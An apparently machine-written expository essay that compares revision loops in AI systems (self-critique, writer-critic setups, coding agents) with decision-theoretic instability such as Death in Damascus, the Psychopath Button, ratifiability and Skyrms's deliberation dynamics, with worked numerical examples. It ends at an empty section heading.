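# Decision instability in AI systems that revise their own choices

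## Revision loops and what it means for them to settle

A revision loop is a procedure that feeds an AI system's output back to the system, or to other systems working with it, for judgement and possible change. Most revision loops use large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it. Developers use the loops to improve software, essays, mathematical proofs and plans, usually in the hope that the output will get better for a while and then stop changing. Often it does, but it can also keep changing without settling, or alternate between the same few versions. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has long dealt with a similar-looking failure, in which an option seems best until the chooser settles on it and then seems worse than the alternative. Comparing the two failures requires specifying what a loop repeats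 and which part of its output stops changing.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a detailed account of one loop in March 2026. One instance of Claude wrote a web page from a short request. A second instance opened the page in a browser, graded it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique, which the first instance used to produce the next version. A run lasted 5 to 15 rounds. When asked for a Dutch art museum's website, the model produced a polished, dark landing page in the ninth round. In the tenth, it scrapped that design and built a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways in place of links.

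If the loop had run for a hundred rounds, it could have come to rest, drifted or cycled. It would have come to rest if the critic ran out of objections and the same page came back each time. It would have drifted if each critique prompted another new design, with no page much like the ones before it. It would have cycled if the critic faulted a plain page as dull and a decorated page as cluttered, so that the writer kept adding ornament and stripping it out. In the actual runs, the grades rose and then levelled off, while some designs changed gradually and others changed direction sharply. The loop's designer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one.

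### How developers build the loops

Two papers set the pattern for revision loops. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes a draft, then repeatedly writes feedback on it and revises it using that feedback until a stop condition is met. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to repeated attempts at a task. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and keeps it in memory for the next attempt.

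Later designs differ mainly in where the criticism comes from. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists five sources: the model itself, external tools such as test suites, other models, memories of earlier attempts, and a search that compares several lines of reasoning. A model that criticizes its own work has the same blind spots it had when it wrote it. Discussion among several models removes this weakness only if the models really differ.

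Some current products therefore separate the critic from the writer. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a grader that compares the output with the user's written criteria, without seeing the reasoning behind it, and sends the work back with a list of faults. The same product can review past sessions on a schedule and reorganise the system's memory, which extends reflection on past attempts to a whole working history. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* defines loops as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met", where an agent is a model that uses tools to work through many steps. Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026) describes a similar command in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which keeps the agent working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

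*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Rethlas, a system with a stricter loop in which one agent writes a proof and another referees it. The referee starts afresh each round, sees only the proof and its references, and lists any errors and gaps. The loop ends when the referee finds none. In a larger system, Danus, three to nine such writers work on parts of one problem and share a store of statements that a referee has accepted. Withdrawing a statement also removes everything that depends on it, so one late correction can undo the results of many earlier rounds.

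A revision loop can also run within a single answer. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they reply, and they may check a provisional result, drop it and try another. Each step continues from all the text so far, and no outside program returns a finished draft to the model, so it is harder to tell where one round ends and the next begins.

### The loop as a map

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes a loop as

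a(t+1) = F(a(t)),

where a(t) is the text after round t and F stands for everything that happens in one round: the instruction, the model and its settings. The text is the state of the loop, and F is a map from each state to the next. For this to work, the state must contain whatever can influence the next round. Self-Refine places all the earlier drafts and critiques in front of the model, so there the state is the whole history. A history only grows and can never return to an earlier value, although the latest draft within it can. When people say that such a loop has settled, they mean that the draft has stopped changing, and a longer history may still start it moving again.

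A fixed point is a state x that the next round leaves unchanged, so F(x) = x. A cycle is a sequence of two or more different states that repeats. Drift is movement that keeps reaching new states without settling at a fixed point or entering a cycle.

The smallest useful example has two possible answers, yes and no, which allow only four revision rules. The first keeps whatever answer it receives, so both answers are fixed points and the loop stays at its starting answer. The second always returns yes, so yes is the only fixed point, and the third does the same with no. The fourth swaps the two answers, so it has no fixed point and the loop alternates between them forever.

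None of these rules can drift. After two revisions the loop has passed through three states, and since only two answers are available, one must have occurred twice, after which the rule repeats itself. The same argument covers any finite set of states, including all texts up to a given length, as long as the rule is deterministic. In practice, though, there are so many possible texts that a loop can drift for as long as anyone runs it. The argument fails for continuous states. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studied a loop that feeds a model a weighted blend of all its candidate next tokens instead of a single chosen one. Small changes in the settings moved the loop between repeating text and chaos, in which tiny differences grow. This system differs from ordinary text generation, in which the context grows.

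Most real loops are also random, because models usually draw each token from a probability distribution. Suppose that a round turns yes into no with probability 0.1 and no into yes with probability 0.3. Neither answer is then a fixed point. If p is the probability of yes in one round, the probability in the next is 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), which equals p when p = 0.75. Over many runs, the share of yes answers therefore settles at three quarters, but individual runs do not settle, and 15 per cent of them still change their answer in each round.

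Exact equality is often too strict a test for prose. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the abstracts of research papers ten times in a row, and they defined an approximate fixed point alongside the exact one. They took the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one version into the next, and divided it by the length of the longer version. A text counts as approximately settled when this ratio stays below 0.02 and the word count changes by less than 3 per cent for two consecutive rounds. Randomness in the model's output gives them a practical reason to use the looser test. At the model's default setting, 47 of the 50 abstracts were unchanged in at least one round, but only 28 were unchanged in the last, so one unchanged round is weak evidence of an exact fixed point.

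The looser test, however, can miss important changes. In an abstract of 1,500 characters, 2 per cent is 30 characters, which is enough to insert the word "not". A text that changes by 1 per cent a round can also pass the test every time while moving far from the original. Tacheny guards against this by comparing each version with both its predecessor and the original, and by measuring closeness of meaning instead of spelling.

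### Wording, answers and acts

Whether a loop has settled depends on which part of its output we track. If a round changes "the answer is 46" to "we obtain 46", only the wording has changed. When the text stops changing, the answer must have stopped changing too, but the answer can stay the same while the wording keeps changing. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated paraphrasing tends to fall into stable cycles. A cycle among sentences with the same meaning doesn't show that the system's answer is changing, and it may not matter unless the goal was variety.

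An act is something the system does, such as changing a file or placing an order. A system's acts and answers can each change without the other. A coding agent may revise its diagnosis of a fault and still make the same repair, or keep one diagnosis while switching between two repairs. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) documents coding agents that reverse their earlier edits or alternate between inconsistent ones. In one run, the agent changed a file at step 14 and restored the original at step 17, after a series of tests failed. That reversal alone looks like a sensible response to new information. It would be part of a cycle if the agent then made the same edit again for the same reasons.

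Unlike drafts, acts also change the situation the next round has to deal with, so the state of a coding loop has to include the files on the disk as well as the text in the model's context. Some acts are also irreversible. Reconsidering an essay wastes some computing time, but a loop that reconsiders a payment it has already sent may be unable to take it back.

### Settling and being right

Whether a draft is a fixed point depends on the revision rule, so reaching one is evidence of truth or quality only to the extent that the rule tests for them. If a critic approves everything, every draft is a fixed point from the first round, however bad it is. The Rethlas loop halts when its referee raises no further objections, and Liu reports that the referee in the related Danus system occasionally accepts a faulty argument.

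In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning every 64 tokens and asked for its current answer. On one mathematics problem, the model answered 37 ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. Stopping the loop after three matching answers would have kept the wrong one. The model probably had not settled on 37 in any strong sense. When Mo and colleagues worded the request in two different ways at the same point in the reasoning, the answers differed 54 per cent of the time in the first tenth of the chain, against 16 per cent in the final third. Many of the early answers seem to have been given because the model was asked for one.

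Revised prose can also become stable without getting better. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, reports experiments in which repeated self-correction often made the wording easier to understand without improving the substance, while the models' bias towards their own output grew with each round. Such a loop could well settle, partly because of that growing bias. Wu and colleagues assessed quality separately by having a different model compare versions of ten abstracts, and it chose the final version every time. This is encouraging for the style of abstracts, but the sample is small and the judgements come from a single model.

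A loop can also reach the right answer without settling, because a later revision can change it. It can also cycle harmlessly between two equally good phrasings or two correct proofs.

### Expected utility and probabilities over one's own acts

An act is not true or false, so it needs a different standard, which in decision theory is usually expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, each possible outcome is given a number for how good it is (its utility), that number is multiplied by the outcome's probability, and the results are added up. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest total.

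Suppose a coding agent must either release a patch now or hold it back for a day of tests. Releasing a working patch has a utility of 10, releasing a faulty one has a utility of −40, and holding the patch back has a utility of 6 whether or not it works. If the patch works with probability 0.9, releasing it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5, so holding it back is better.

While it is undecided, the agent can also assign probabilities to its own acts, say 0.5 to releasing and 0.5 to holding back. Decision theorists call these probabilities a state of indecision. They matter whenever the choice is evidence about something else, even though the agent is about to determine which act occurs. Suppose the agent tends to release when the code is clean, so that 95 per cent of the patches it releases work, compared with 85 per cent of those it holds back. At even odds, the chance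 that the patch works is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.9, the figure used above. As the agent becomes surer that it will release, that chance rises towards 0.95 and the expected utility of releasing rises towards 7.5. Releasing has a higher expected utility than holding back once the probability of releasing passes 0.7.

In this example, each choice looks best when the agent assumes it has settled on that choice. Decision theorists call such a choice ratifiable, and the agent could rest at either one. If releasing were instead a sign of haste, and the two percentages were swapped, settling on either choice would make the other look better, so neither would be ratifiable.

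## Choices that look wrong once they are made

Decision theorists usually introduce choices with no ratifiable option through an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night. Death finds him there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turned the story into a decision problem by giving Death an appointment book. The book lists one city for the next day, and the man dies if and only if he is in that city. Its entries were written weeks earlier, based on highly reliable predictions of where people will be. The man knows all this, but not which city the book lists.

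Let survival have a utility of 10 and death a utility of 0.

| | Book lists Damascus | Book lists Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the predictions are right nine times out of ten, whichever city the man chooses, and he is leaning towards Aleppo, with a probability of 0.7 that he will go. The probability that the book lists Aleppo is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Staying in Damascus has an expected utility of 6.6 and going to Aleppo has 3.4, so his leaning towards Aleppo has made Damascus look better. If he leans towards Damascus to the same degree, the two figures swap. In general, if he will go with probability p, staying has an expected utility of 1 + 8p and going has 9 − 8p. The more firmly he settles on a city, the worse it looks, and once he is certain of going to Aleppo, going is worth 1 and staying is worth 9.

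### Causal and evidential expected utility

In these sums, the man used the same probability for the book's entry, 0.66, to assess both cities. This is the method of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they can be expected to cause. His journey can't change an entry made weeks ago, so he holds the probability of each entry fixed while he compares the two acts. Formally, the expected utility of an act A is the sum of P(K) × U(A and K) over all states K, where the states are the possible facts outside the agent's influence.

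Evidential decision theory replaces P(K) with P(K given A), the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. It then ranks acts by how good the news would be that the agent had performed them. If the man goes to Aleppo, the book probably lists Aleppo, so going has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Staying has the same expected utility, and neither figure depends on which city he is leaning towards.

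Causal and evidential decision theory agree whenever an act is evidence only about things it helps to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and influence with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the second, although the first toss has no effect on the second. Causal theorists hold that a choice should aim to bring about good outcomes, and that an act's being a sign of a good outcome is no further reason to choose it.

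### Ratifiability and decision instability

Richard Jeffrey added ratifiability to evidential decision theory, hoping to make its advice match that of causal decision theory. His definition distinguishes deciding on an act from performing it. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act has the highest expected utility given the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. Suppose the man has decided on Aleppo but might still end up in Damascus by mistake. If the predictions track his decision, the book probably lists Aleppo wherever he ends up. Staying in Damascus would then be better, so the decision is not ratifiable.

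Paul Weirich and William Harper later gave the idea a causal form that doesn't use slips. The agent supposes that it takes option A, updates the probabilities of the states accordingly, and uses those probabilities in the causal formula to score every option. A is ratifiable if no other option scores higher. If the man supposes that he goes to Aleppo, going scores 1 and staying scores 9. If he supposes that he stays, the scores are reversed, so neither option is ratifiable.

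Tossing a coin would be ratifiable if Death could not predict how it would land, because the book's entry would then be no more likely to match the man's location than to miss it. A variant of Weirich's that Armendt (2019) discusses in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* rules this out, because Death would know if the man used a coin and would find him wherever he was. Harper's rule, as Weirich reports it in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, is to maximize causal expected utility among the ratifiable options. Without the coin, no option is ratifiable, so the rule cannot select one. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) argues that in one version of the Damascus case an option is rational even though it is not ratifiable, so a lack of ratifiability may not be enough to rule an option out.

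A decision is unstable when settling on any available option gives a reason to prefer another. This can happen without a supernatural predictor. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* describes a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria and knows that one of two generals has orders to burn it. History books record that the library burned, so whichever general the traveller stops, the other must have had the orders.

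Gallow also calls a theory "unstable" if its advice changes as the agent's expectations about its own choice change. Causal decision theory is unstable in this sense even where the decision itself is not. One example is the earlier patch case, in the version where releasing was a sign of clean code.

Regret after bad luck is a more familiar experience that can look like decision instability. An agent that releases a patch with a 95 per cent chance of working may wish it had waited when the patch fails, but releasing it looked best when the agent decided, and it learned of the failure only afterwards. The man from Damascus, by contrast, has a reason to turn back during his journey, before he has learned anything about how it will end.

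Instability also differs from indifference, as adding a small bonus shows. Someone who doesn't care which of two identical boxes to open will take the one with an extra $10 attached. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, attaches such a bonus to an unstable choice. A game show host who predicts contestants very reliably puts $100 in whichever box he expects the contestant to leave closed, and opening box A earns an extra $10 wherever the $100 is. A contestant who settles on A becomes sure that the $100 is in B, so A is worth $10 and B is worth $100. A contestant who settles on B becomes sure that the $100 is in A, so A is worth $110 and B is worth nothing. With the bonus, A looks better whenever the chance that it holds the $100 is above 45 per cent instead of 50, but settling on either box still makes the other more attractive.

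People also change their minds because of outside information. If a clerk who has seen the appointment book tells the man that it lists Aleppo, he has a good reason to stay in Damascus, and staying gives him no new reason to leave. In the unstable case, the only new information he has is which way his own deliberation is leaning.

### The Psychopath Button

In Damascus the two options are equally bad, and few people have a firm view about which one the man should take. In 2007 Andy Egan published cases in which most readers do have a firm view and causal decision theory seems to give the wrong answer. In the best known, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live alongside them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

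Suppose pressing is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and refraining is worth 0. If s is the probability that he is a psychopath, pressing has a causal expected utility of 10(1 − s) − 90s = 10 − 100s, which is positive only when s is below 0.1. Pressing can't make him a psychopath, but it is strong evidence that he is one. Suppose also that s is 0.05 if Paul settles on refraining and 0.95 if he settles on pressing.

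| | Utility of pressing | Utility of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Paul has settled on refraining | 5 | 0 |
| Paul has settled on pressing | −85 | 0 |

If Paul has decided to refrain, he would do better to press, and if he has decided to press, he would do much better to refrain. Neither option is therefore ratifiable. Even a slight inclination to press makes pressing look like a mistake. If Paul gives himself a probability p of pressing, then s = 0.05 + 0.9p, which passes 0.1, the point at which the advice changes, once p is above one in eighteen.

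### The argument that instability is a defect

Gibbard and Harper attributed the oddity to the cases rather than the theory. Plommer remarks that this is little help to someone who has to decide what to do in such a case. Egan argued that such cases refute causal decision theory. Armendt quotes Egan's argument, which was about a similar case involving a would-be assassin. Applied to the button, the argument has four premises.

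1. Of two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.
2. If Paul chooses to press, he will confidently expect pressing to kill him.
3. Paul starts out fairly sure that he will refrain, and on those beliefs causal decision theory recommends pressing.
4. A correct theory of rational choice does not recommend irrational choices.

It follows that causal decision theory is incorrect. The first premise sounds like common sense, but it makes both choices irrational in Damascus, because whichever city the man chooses, he will be confident that the other would have been better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arif Ahmed raised a similar objection in 2012, arguing that Egan's analysis makes every option irrational when extended to some other decision problems. Egan's supporters could restrict the premise to cases where some option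 satisfies it, but they would then need a separate account of Damascus.

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007) starts from a different principle, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. In an unstable problem, the agent can foresee that settling on either act will make the other look better. Standard causal decision theory still recommends whichever act the agent's current beliefs favour, so it recommends decisions that the agent can foresee regretting. This argument doesn't depend on the intuition that Paul should refrain, and it applies equally to Damascus. Arntzenius keeps causal reasoning but requires a rational person to be in deliberational equilibrium, a state of indecision that further deliberation does not change.

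Gallow's complaint is that if a choice is rational before someone makes it, it should still be rational once they make it. Under causal decision theory, Paul can have permission to press but lose it as soon as he presses, and Gallow doubts that this was ever a real permission. The same complaint applies to prohibitions that lapse once someone breaks them, as can happen in the first version of the patch example.

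In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a rival to both theories, Yudkowsky and Soares identify another fault in causal decision theory. The man in Damascus never believes that he is likely to escape, yet he calculates as if Death's location were independent of his own. With the numbers used here, a man evenly divided between the cities assigns each an expected utility of 5, although he believes he has only a one in ten chance of surviving, which gives an expected utility of 1. A causal theorist can answer that the figures are meant to rank the acts, not to forecast the outcome, which explains the mismatch but doesn't help the man choose.

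### Armendt's defence

Armendt replies that Egan's argument mixes up Paul's beliefs at two different times. At first Paul believes that he is probably not a psychopath, so pressing is the better act. Once he has settled on pressing, he believes that he probably is one, and causal decision theory then recommends refraining. The theory ranks acts by the agent's current beliefs, so the recommendation in the third premise no longer holds once Paul has the beliefs in the second. Egan describes causal theorists as holding fixed their initial views about how the world works, but Armendt denies that they are committed to this.

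On this account, a person deliberating about an unstable choice receives a series of recommendations, each correct for the beliefs they hold at that moment. Armendt compares the theory to an adviser, whom we would distrust for wavering without reason but not for changing their advice as relevant information came in. When deliberation ends, whether because the person reaches a balance, gets tired or runs out of time, the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility given their beliefs at that point.

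Armendt also questions the intuition that only refraining is rational. It seems to come from stopping after one step of deliberation, in which Paul considers pressing, infers that he is a psychopath and recoils. With another step, he would notice that a person who recoils is probably not a psychopath, which makes pressing attractive again. Stopping after the first step needs a justification, and Egan's example doesn't include one. Continued deliberation tends towards a point where both acts look equally good, so Armendt suggests that someone who recognises the pattern can skip the calculation and pick either act.

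I find no gap in this answer to Egan's third premise as Egan words it, but Gallow's complaint is harder to meet.

Suppose Paul acts at once, while he still gives himself a 5 per cent chance of being a psychopath. By Armendt's standard he may press, since pressing is worth 5. But choosing to press gives him evidence that lowers its worth to −85. The dispute is over whether Paul must count the choice itself as evidence when making it. James Joyce, who also defends causal theory, holds that Paul must first use all the free information his deliberation provides. Armendt thinks that is good advice but not part of the theory, partly because deliberation uses resources. He also accepts that Paul may foresee regretting his act. Every act open to Paul carries some such regret, so the regret alone can't count against any particular act.

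The size of the shortfall might matter, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Gallow and David Barnett to measure how far each option falls short of its rival, supposing the agent takes it. Pressing falls short by 85 and refraining by only 5, so under this proposal Paul should refrain. In Damascus both cities fall short by 8, so they tie. Both results fit most people's judgements. Jack Spencer objects that in some other cases the proposal forbids an option that the agent is going to take and that has better prospects than all the others.

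Other replies concede less to Egan. Schwarz denies that a rational follower of causal theory would decide to press the button; such a person should end up undecided, and unsure whether they are a psychopath. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the older objection from Newcomb's problem, where causal theorists already accept an act that is evidence of an unfavourable prediction. Williamson's *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also appeals to what causal theorists accept in that problem. The comparison defends causal theory only to people who already accepted its advice in Newcomb's problem, and Ahmed himself later argued for evidential theory.

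### What evidential theory avoids, and what it costs

Evidential decision theory values pressing at −85 and refraining at 0 whichever way Paul is leaning, so its advice to him doesn't change. In the Damascus case it rates the two cities equally, so a small bonus can settle the choice. *Death in Damascus*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, notes that an evidential agent will choose the city where its last days would be more comfortable. Once the man has chosen, he may still believe that he would probably have survived in the other city, but evidential theory gives that belief no weight.

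Evidential theory has a drawback when an act is a bad sign but does no harm. Suppose a second button kills nobody. People who are not psychopaths receive 11 if they press it and 10 if they don't, while psychopaths receive nothing either way. If pressing is as strong a sign of psychopathy as before, its evidential value is 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, compared with 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 for refraining. Evidential theory therefore recommends refraining, although pressing can't make anyone worse off and might bring an extra unit.

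This advice violates a causal version of Savage's Sure Thing Principle. The principle concerns a fact that the choice doesn't affect, here whether the person is a psychopath. If two acts are equally good if the person is a psychopath, the comparison should depend only on what happens if the person is not, and in that case pressing is better. The problem extends well beyond evidential theory. Gallow proves that, given modest assumptions, no theory whose advice stays fixed as the agent's leanings change can satisfy the principle. One such assumption is that it is irrational to choose an option whose best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative.

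Causal theory is also hard to repair by having agents anticipate what their acts will teach them. The obvious way to do this is to assess each act with the beliefs the agent would have on performing it, but this gives −85 for pressing and 0 for refraining, which are exactly the evidential values. *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma* (Fusco 2022) shows that, on a standard account of counterfactual conditionals, a causal theory amended in this way recommends an act exactly when evidential theory does. Ratifiability avoids this equivalence because it assesses the rival acts with the same updated beliefs, but that comparison leaves Paul without an acceptable option.

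*Egan and Agents* presents a dilemma, with counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory, and proposes a modified evidential theory as the way out. An older defence by Ellery Eells keeps the evidential formula and appeals to self-knowledge. If Paul's beliefs and desires link his act to psychopathy, and he already knows them, then the act gives him no further evidence that he is a psychopath. Pressing the harmless button would no longer be bad news, and he could collect the extra unit. But the probability of being a psychopath would then be the same on either act, as in the causal formula, and it would change whenever deliberation changed what he knew about himself. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that the two theories agree in the Damascus case only under further, questionable assumptions. Where those assumptions hold, evidential theory has the same instability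 as causal theory.

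## Deliberation as a process and the state where it rests

As the man in Damascus leans further towards one city, he gains evidence about which city is in Death's appointment book, and that evidence changes how good both cities look. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled this feedback mathematically in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). In his model, the agent starts in a state of indecision and revises it in repeated rounds, each starting from the result of the last, until the state stops changing.

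In each round, the agent starts from the probabilities it currently gives to its own acts and works out what they imply about the facts it is unsure of, such as the entry in the book. It uses the resulting probabilities of those facts to calculate the expected utility of each act. It then averages the expected utilities, weighting each by the probability of the act, to get a value called the status quo. Finally, it shifts some probability towards the acts whose expected utility is higher than the status quo.

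Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, gives Skyrms's reason for continuing to deliberate instead of immediately performing the act that looks best. If the agent thinks another round of deliberation might change its decision, and another round uses no resources, then acting now would be incoherent. Real deliberation does use resources, so Skyrms's programs stop when the remaining gain is small enough.

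Skyrms leaves open exactly how much probability moves in a round. He requires only that the rule "seek the good". Such a rule may raise an act's probability only if the act beats the status quo, and it must raise the total probability of all the acts that do. In a deliberational equilibrium, the agent's probabilities for both its acts and the facts have stopped changing.

### The Nash rule and the size of a step

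One rule that seeks the good comes from a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Let Cov(A), the "covetability" of act A, be A's advantage over the status quo, or zero if it has none. The new probability of A is

P'(A) = (k P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + sum of Cov),

where the sum runs over all the acts. Skyrms calls the positive number k the index of caution. A large k makes the old probabilities count for more, so the agent moves in smaller steps.

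In the Damascus case, survival is worth 10 and death is worth 0, and this time Death's predictions are perfect. If the man will go to Aleppo with probability p, going is worth 10(1 − p) and staying is worth 10p. He starts at p = 0.8, so going is worth 2, staying is worth 8, and the status quo is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2. Only staying is worth more than the status quo, and its covetability is 8 − 3.2 = 4.8. With k = 10, his new probability of going is 8 / 14.8, or about 0.54. With k = 1, it is 0.8 / 5.8, or about 0.14.

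| Round | Probability of Aleppo, k = 10 | Probability of Aleppo, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.541 | 0.138 |
| 2 | 0.518 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.887 |
| 5 | 0.502 | 0.113 |

The cautious man's probability of going to Aleppo approaches one half, where both cities are worth 5 and he has no reason to change it. The incautious man overcorrects, leaning further the other way each time, until his probability alternates between about 0.887 and 0.113.

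We can derive from the rule the value of k at which one pattern changes to the other. When p is above one half, staying has a covetability of 10p(2p − 1), so the next value of p is kp / (k + 10p(2p − 1)). If p exceeds one half by a small amount d, the covetability is roughly 10d and the next value of p is roughly 1/2 + (1 − 5/k)d. So one round multiplies the distance from one half by roughly 1 − 5/k. By symmetry, the same is true when p is below one half. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires k > 2.5. When k is between 2.5 and 5, the man still overshoots, but by less each time.

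We can also solve for the cycle exactly. If the man alternates between p and 1 − p, substituting 1 − p for the left side of the rule and simplifying gives p(1 − p) = k/10. For k = 1, the solutions are 0.887 and 0.113. The maximum of p(1 − p) is 1/4, at p = 1/2, so there is no such cycle when k is 2.5 or more.

In both columns of the table, the man faces the same payoffs and the same predictor, neither city is ratifiable, and there is an equilibrium at one half. The step size alone causes the cycle, so seeing an agent swing between two options doesn't show that it lacks an equilibrium. *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo, 2008), an online simulator of Skyrms's model that includes the Damascus case, comes with advice to increase k if the process fails to reach an equilibrium.

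Higher stakes require a larger k for deliberation to settle. If survival is worth 100 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 25, and the man who settled with k = 10 would cycle. A less reliable predictor lowers the threshold because it weakens the feedback. If survival is worth 10 and predictions are right nine times out of ten, the threshold falls from 2.5 to 2.

A different rule can also change the path. Harper's *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) focuses on Skyrms's "Darwin" rule, which multiplies the probability of each act by its expected utility divided by the status quo. From p = 0.8, this gives 0.8 × 2 / 3.2 = 0.5, so the man reaches equilibrium in one round. But the result depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 100 to both payoffs doesn't change the man's preferences, yet his first round then takes him only from 0.80 to 0.79.

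### Why an equilibrium exists, and why deliberation may miss it

With two acts, a state of indecision is a single number p between 0 and 1, and a round of deliberation turns it into another number in that range. Suppose small changes in p produce only small changes in the result. The result is at least p when p is 0 and at most p when p is 1. For some p, the result must therefore equal p, because a continuous curve that starts on or above the diagonal of a square and ends on or below it has to meet the diagonal.

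Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any number of acts. The possible states of indecision over three acts form a triangle, those over four acts form a tetrahedron, and so on. These shapes are all closed, bounded and convex, where "convex" means that a set contains the straight line between any two of its points. According to the theorem, any continuous map from a set with these three properties to itself leaves at least one point where it was.

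A fixed point of the Nash rule is also a state in which no act is better than the status quo. The status quo is an average, so at least one act that the agent might perform is no better than it and therefore has zero covetability. If any other act had positive covetability, the rule would lower the first act's probability, and the state would not be fixed. Pacuit notes that all rules that seek the good have the same fixed points, so the step size can affect whether the man reaches one half but not whether one half is an equilibrium.

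The argument depends on continuity. Suppose Death waits in Aleppo if the man's probability p of going there is at least one half, and otherwise waits in Damascus. At every value of p, including one half, one city is safe and the other fatal. The man always has a reason to move towards the safe city, so there is no equilibrium.

Even where an equilibrium exists, the theorem does not show whether deliberation moves toward it. With k = 1, a small distance from one half grows fourfold in each round, so a man who begins at 0.51 moves away, and only one who begins at exactly one half stays there. Harper writes that a rule that seeks the good "will lead to" an equilibrium when the feedback is continuous. The Nash rule with k = 1 meets both conditions but leads to a cycle, so only the weaker claim, that an equilibrium exists, is correct.

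Deliberation can also settle on the wrong option. In the earlier patch example, where releasing is a sign of clean code, a cautious deliberator that starts at even odds is below the 0.7 threshold, so it settles on holding the patch back. That is worth 6, while settling on releasing would have been worth 7.5. Harper finds a similar fault in a game where players who start at even odds settle on an option worth 0.6 to the first player. He argues that rational players would reach an outcome worth 1.

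Schwarz observes that agents who leap straight to the best equilibrium generally do better than agents who move gradually, as in Skyrms's model. But the gradual agent changes its beliefs in response to evidence about what it will do, whereas the leaping agent adopts a belief because things would go well if it were true. That is an odd way to form beliefs, and nothing in the model explains it.

### The Psychopath Button

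The only equilibrium in Paul's case is the point found earlier, where his probability of pressing is 1/18 and pressing is as good as refraining.

Suppose Paul begins certain that he will refrain. With k = 10, his probability of pressing rises to 1/3, falls to 0.18 and then 0.15, and after that slowly approaches 1/18. With k = 1, it jumps to 0.83, drops to 0.014, and ends up alternating between about 0.79 and 0.015. So with k = 1, Paul alternates between being nearly certain he will refrain and being inclined to press for as long as he keeps deliberating.

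### What to do at equilibrium

When deliberation reaches equilibrium, the man in Damascus gives each city a probability of one half, and Paul gives pressing a probability of 1/18. Neither has acted yet, and causal theorists disagree about what should happen next.

Arntzenius wants to rule out foreseeable regret. As Plommer reconstructs the proposal, the agent should make a mixed decision, which means choosing probabilities for the acts instead of a single act. The man would decide to go to Aleppo with probability one half, and Paul would decide to press with probability 1/18. Each already believes that he will act with those probabilities, so he learns nothing new by making the decision. If the mixed decision is worth the average of its acts, it's as good as every alternative, and he has no reason to wish he had decided otherwise.

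Joyce reaches the same probabilities by a different argument. A man who is 80 per cent sure he will go to Aleppo calculates that staying is better. He therefore expects to do what he judges worse, which conflicts with his belief that he will choose rationally. He can remove the conflict by thinking further, which has no downside for him, and it disappears only when both cities look equally good. Joyce holds that any act is then permissible, so the man may simply go to Aleppo, and Paul may press the button or refrain.

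They disagree about whether foreseen regret counts against an act. If the man follows Joyce and sets off for Aleppo, he'll soon be sure Death is waiting there and wish he had stayed. Like Armendt, Joyce doesn't count this against going, since staying would have brought the same regret.

Arntzenius's proposal only postpones the regret. A mixed decision still has to end in a single act. Once the man is on the road to Aleppo, he is sure of where he's going, whatever led him there, and Damascus looks better. Plommer considers this a serious objection to which Arntzenius has no adequate reply. The objection leaves the mixed decision with little advantage over Joyce's advice in the Damascus case.

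In Paul's case, Joyce's advice seems less attractive because it permits pressing. Arntzenius's advice at least makes pressing unlikely. But neither will satisfy someone who agrees with Egan that only refraining is rational, because at the equilibrium, pressing and refraining are equally good.

### Predictors who foresee how indecision ends

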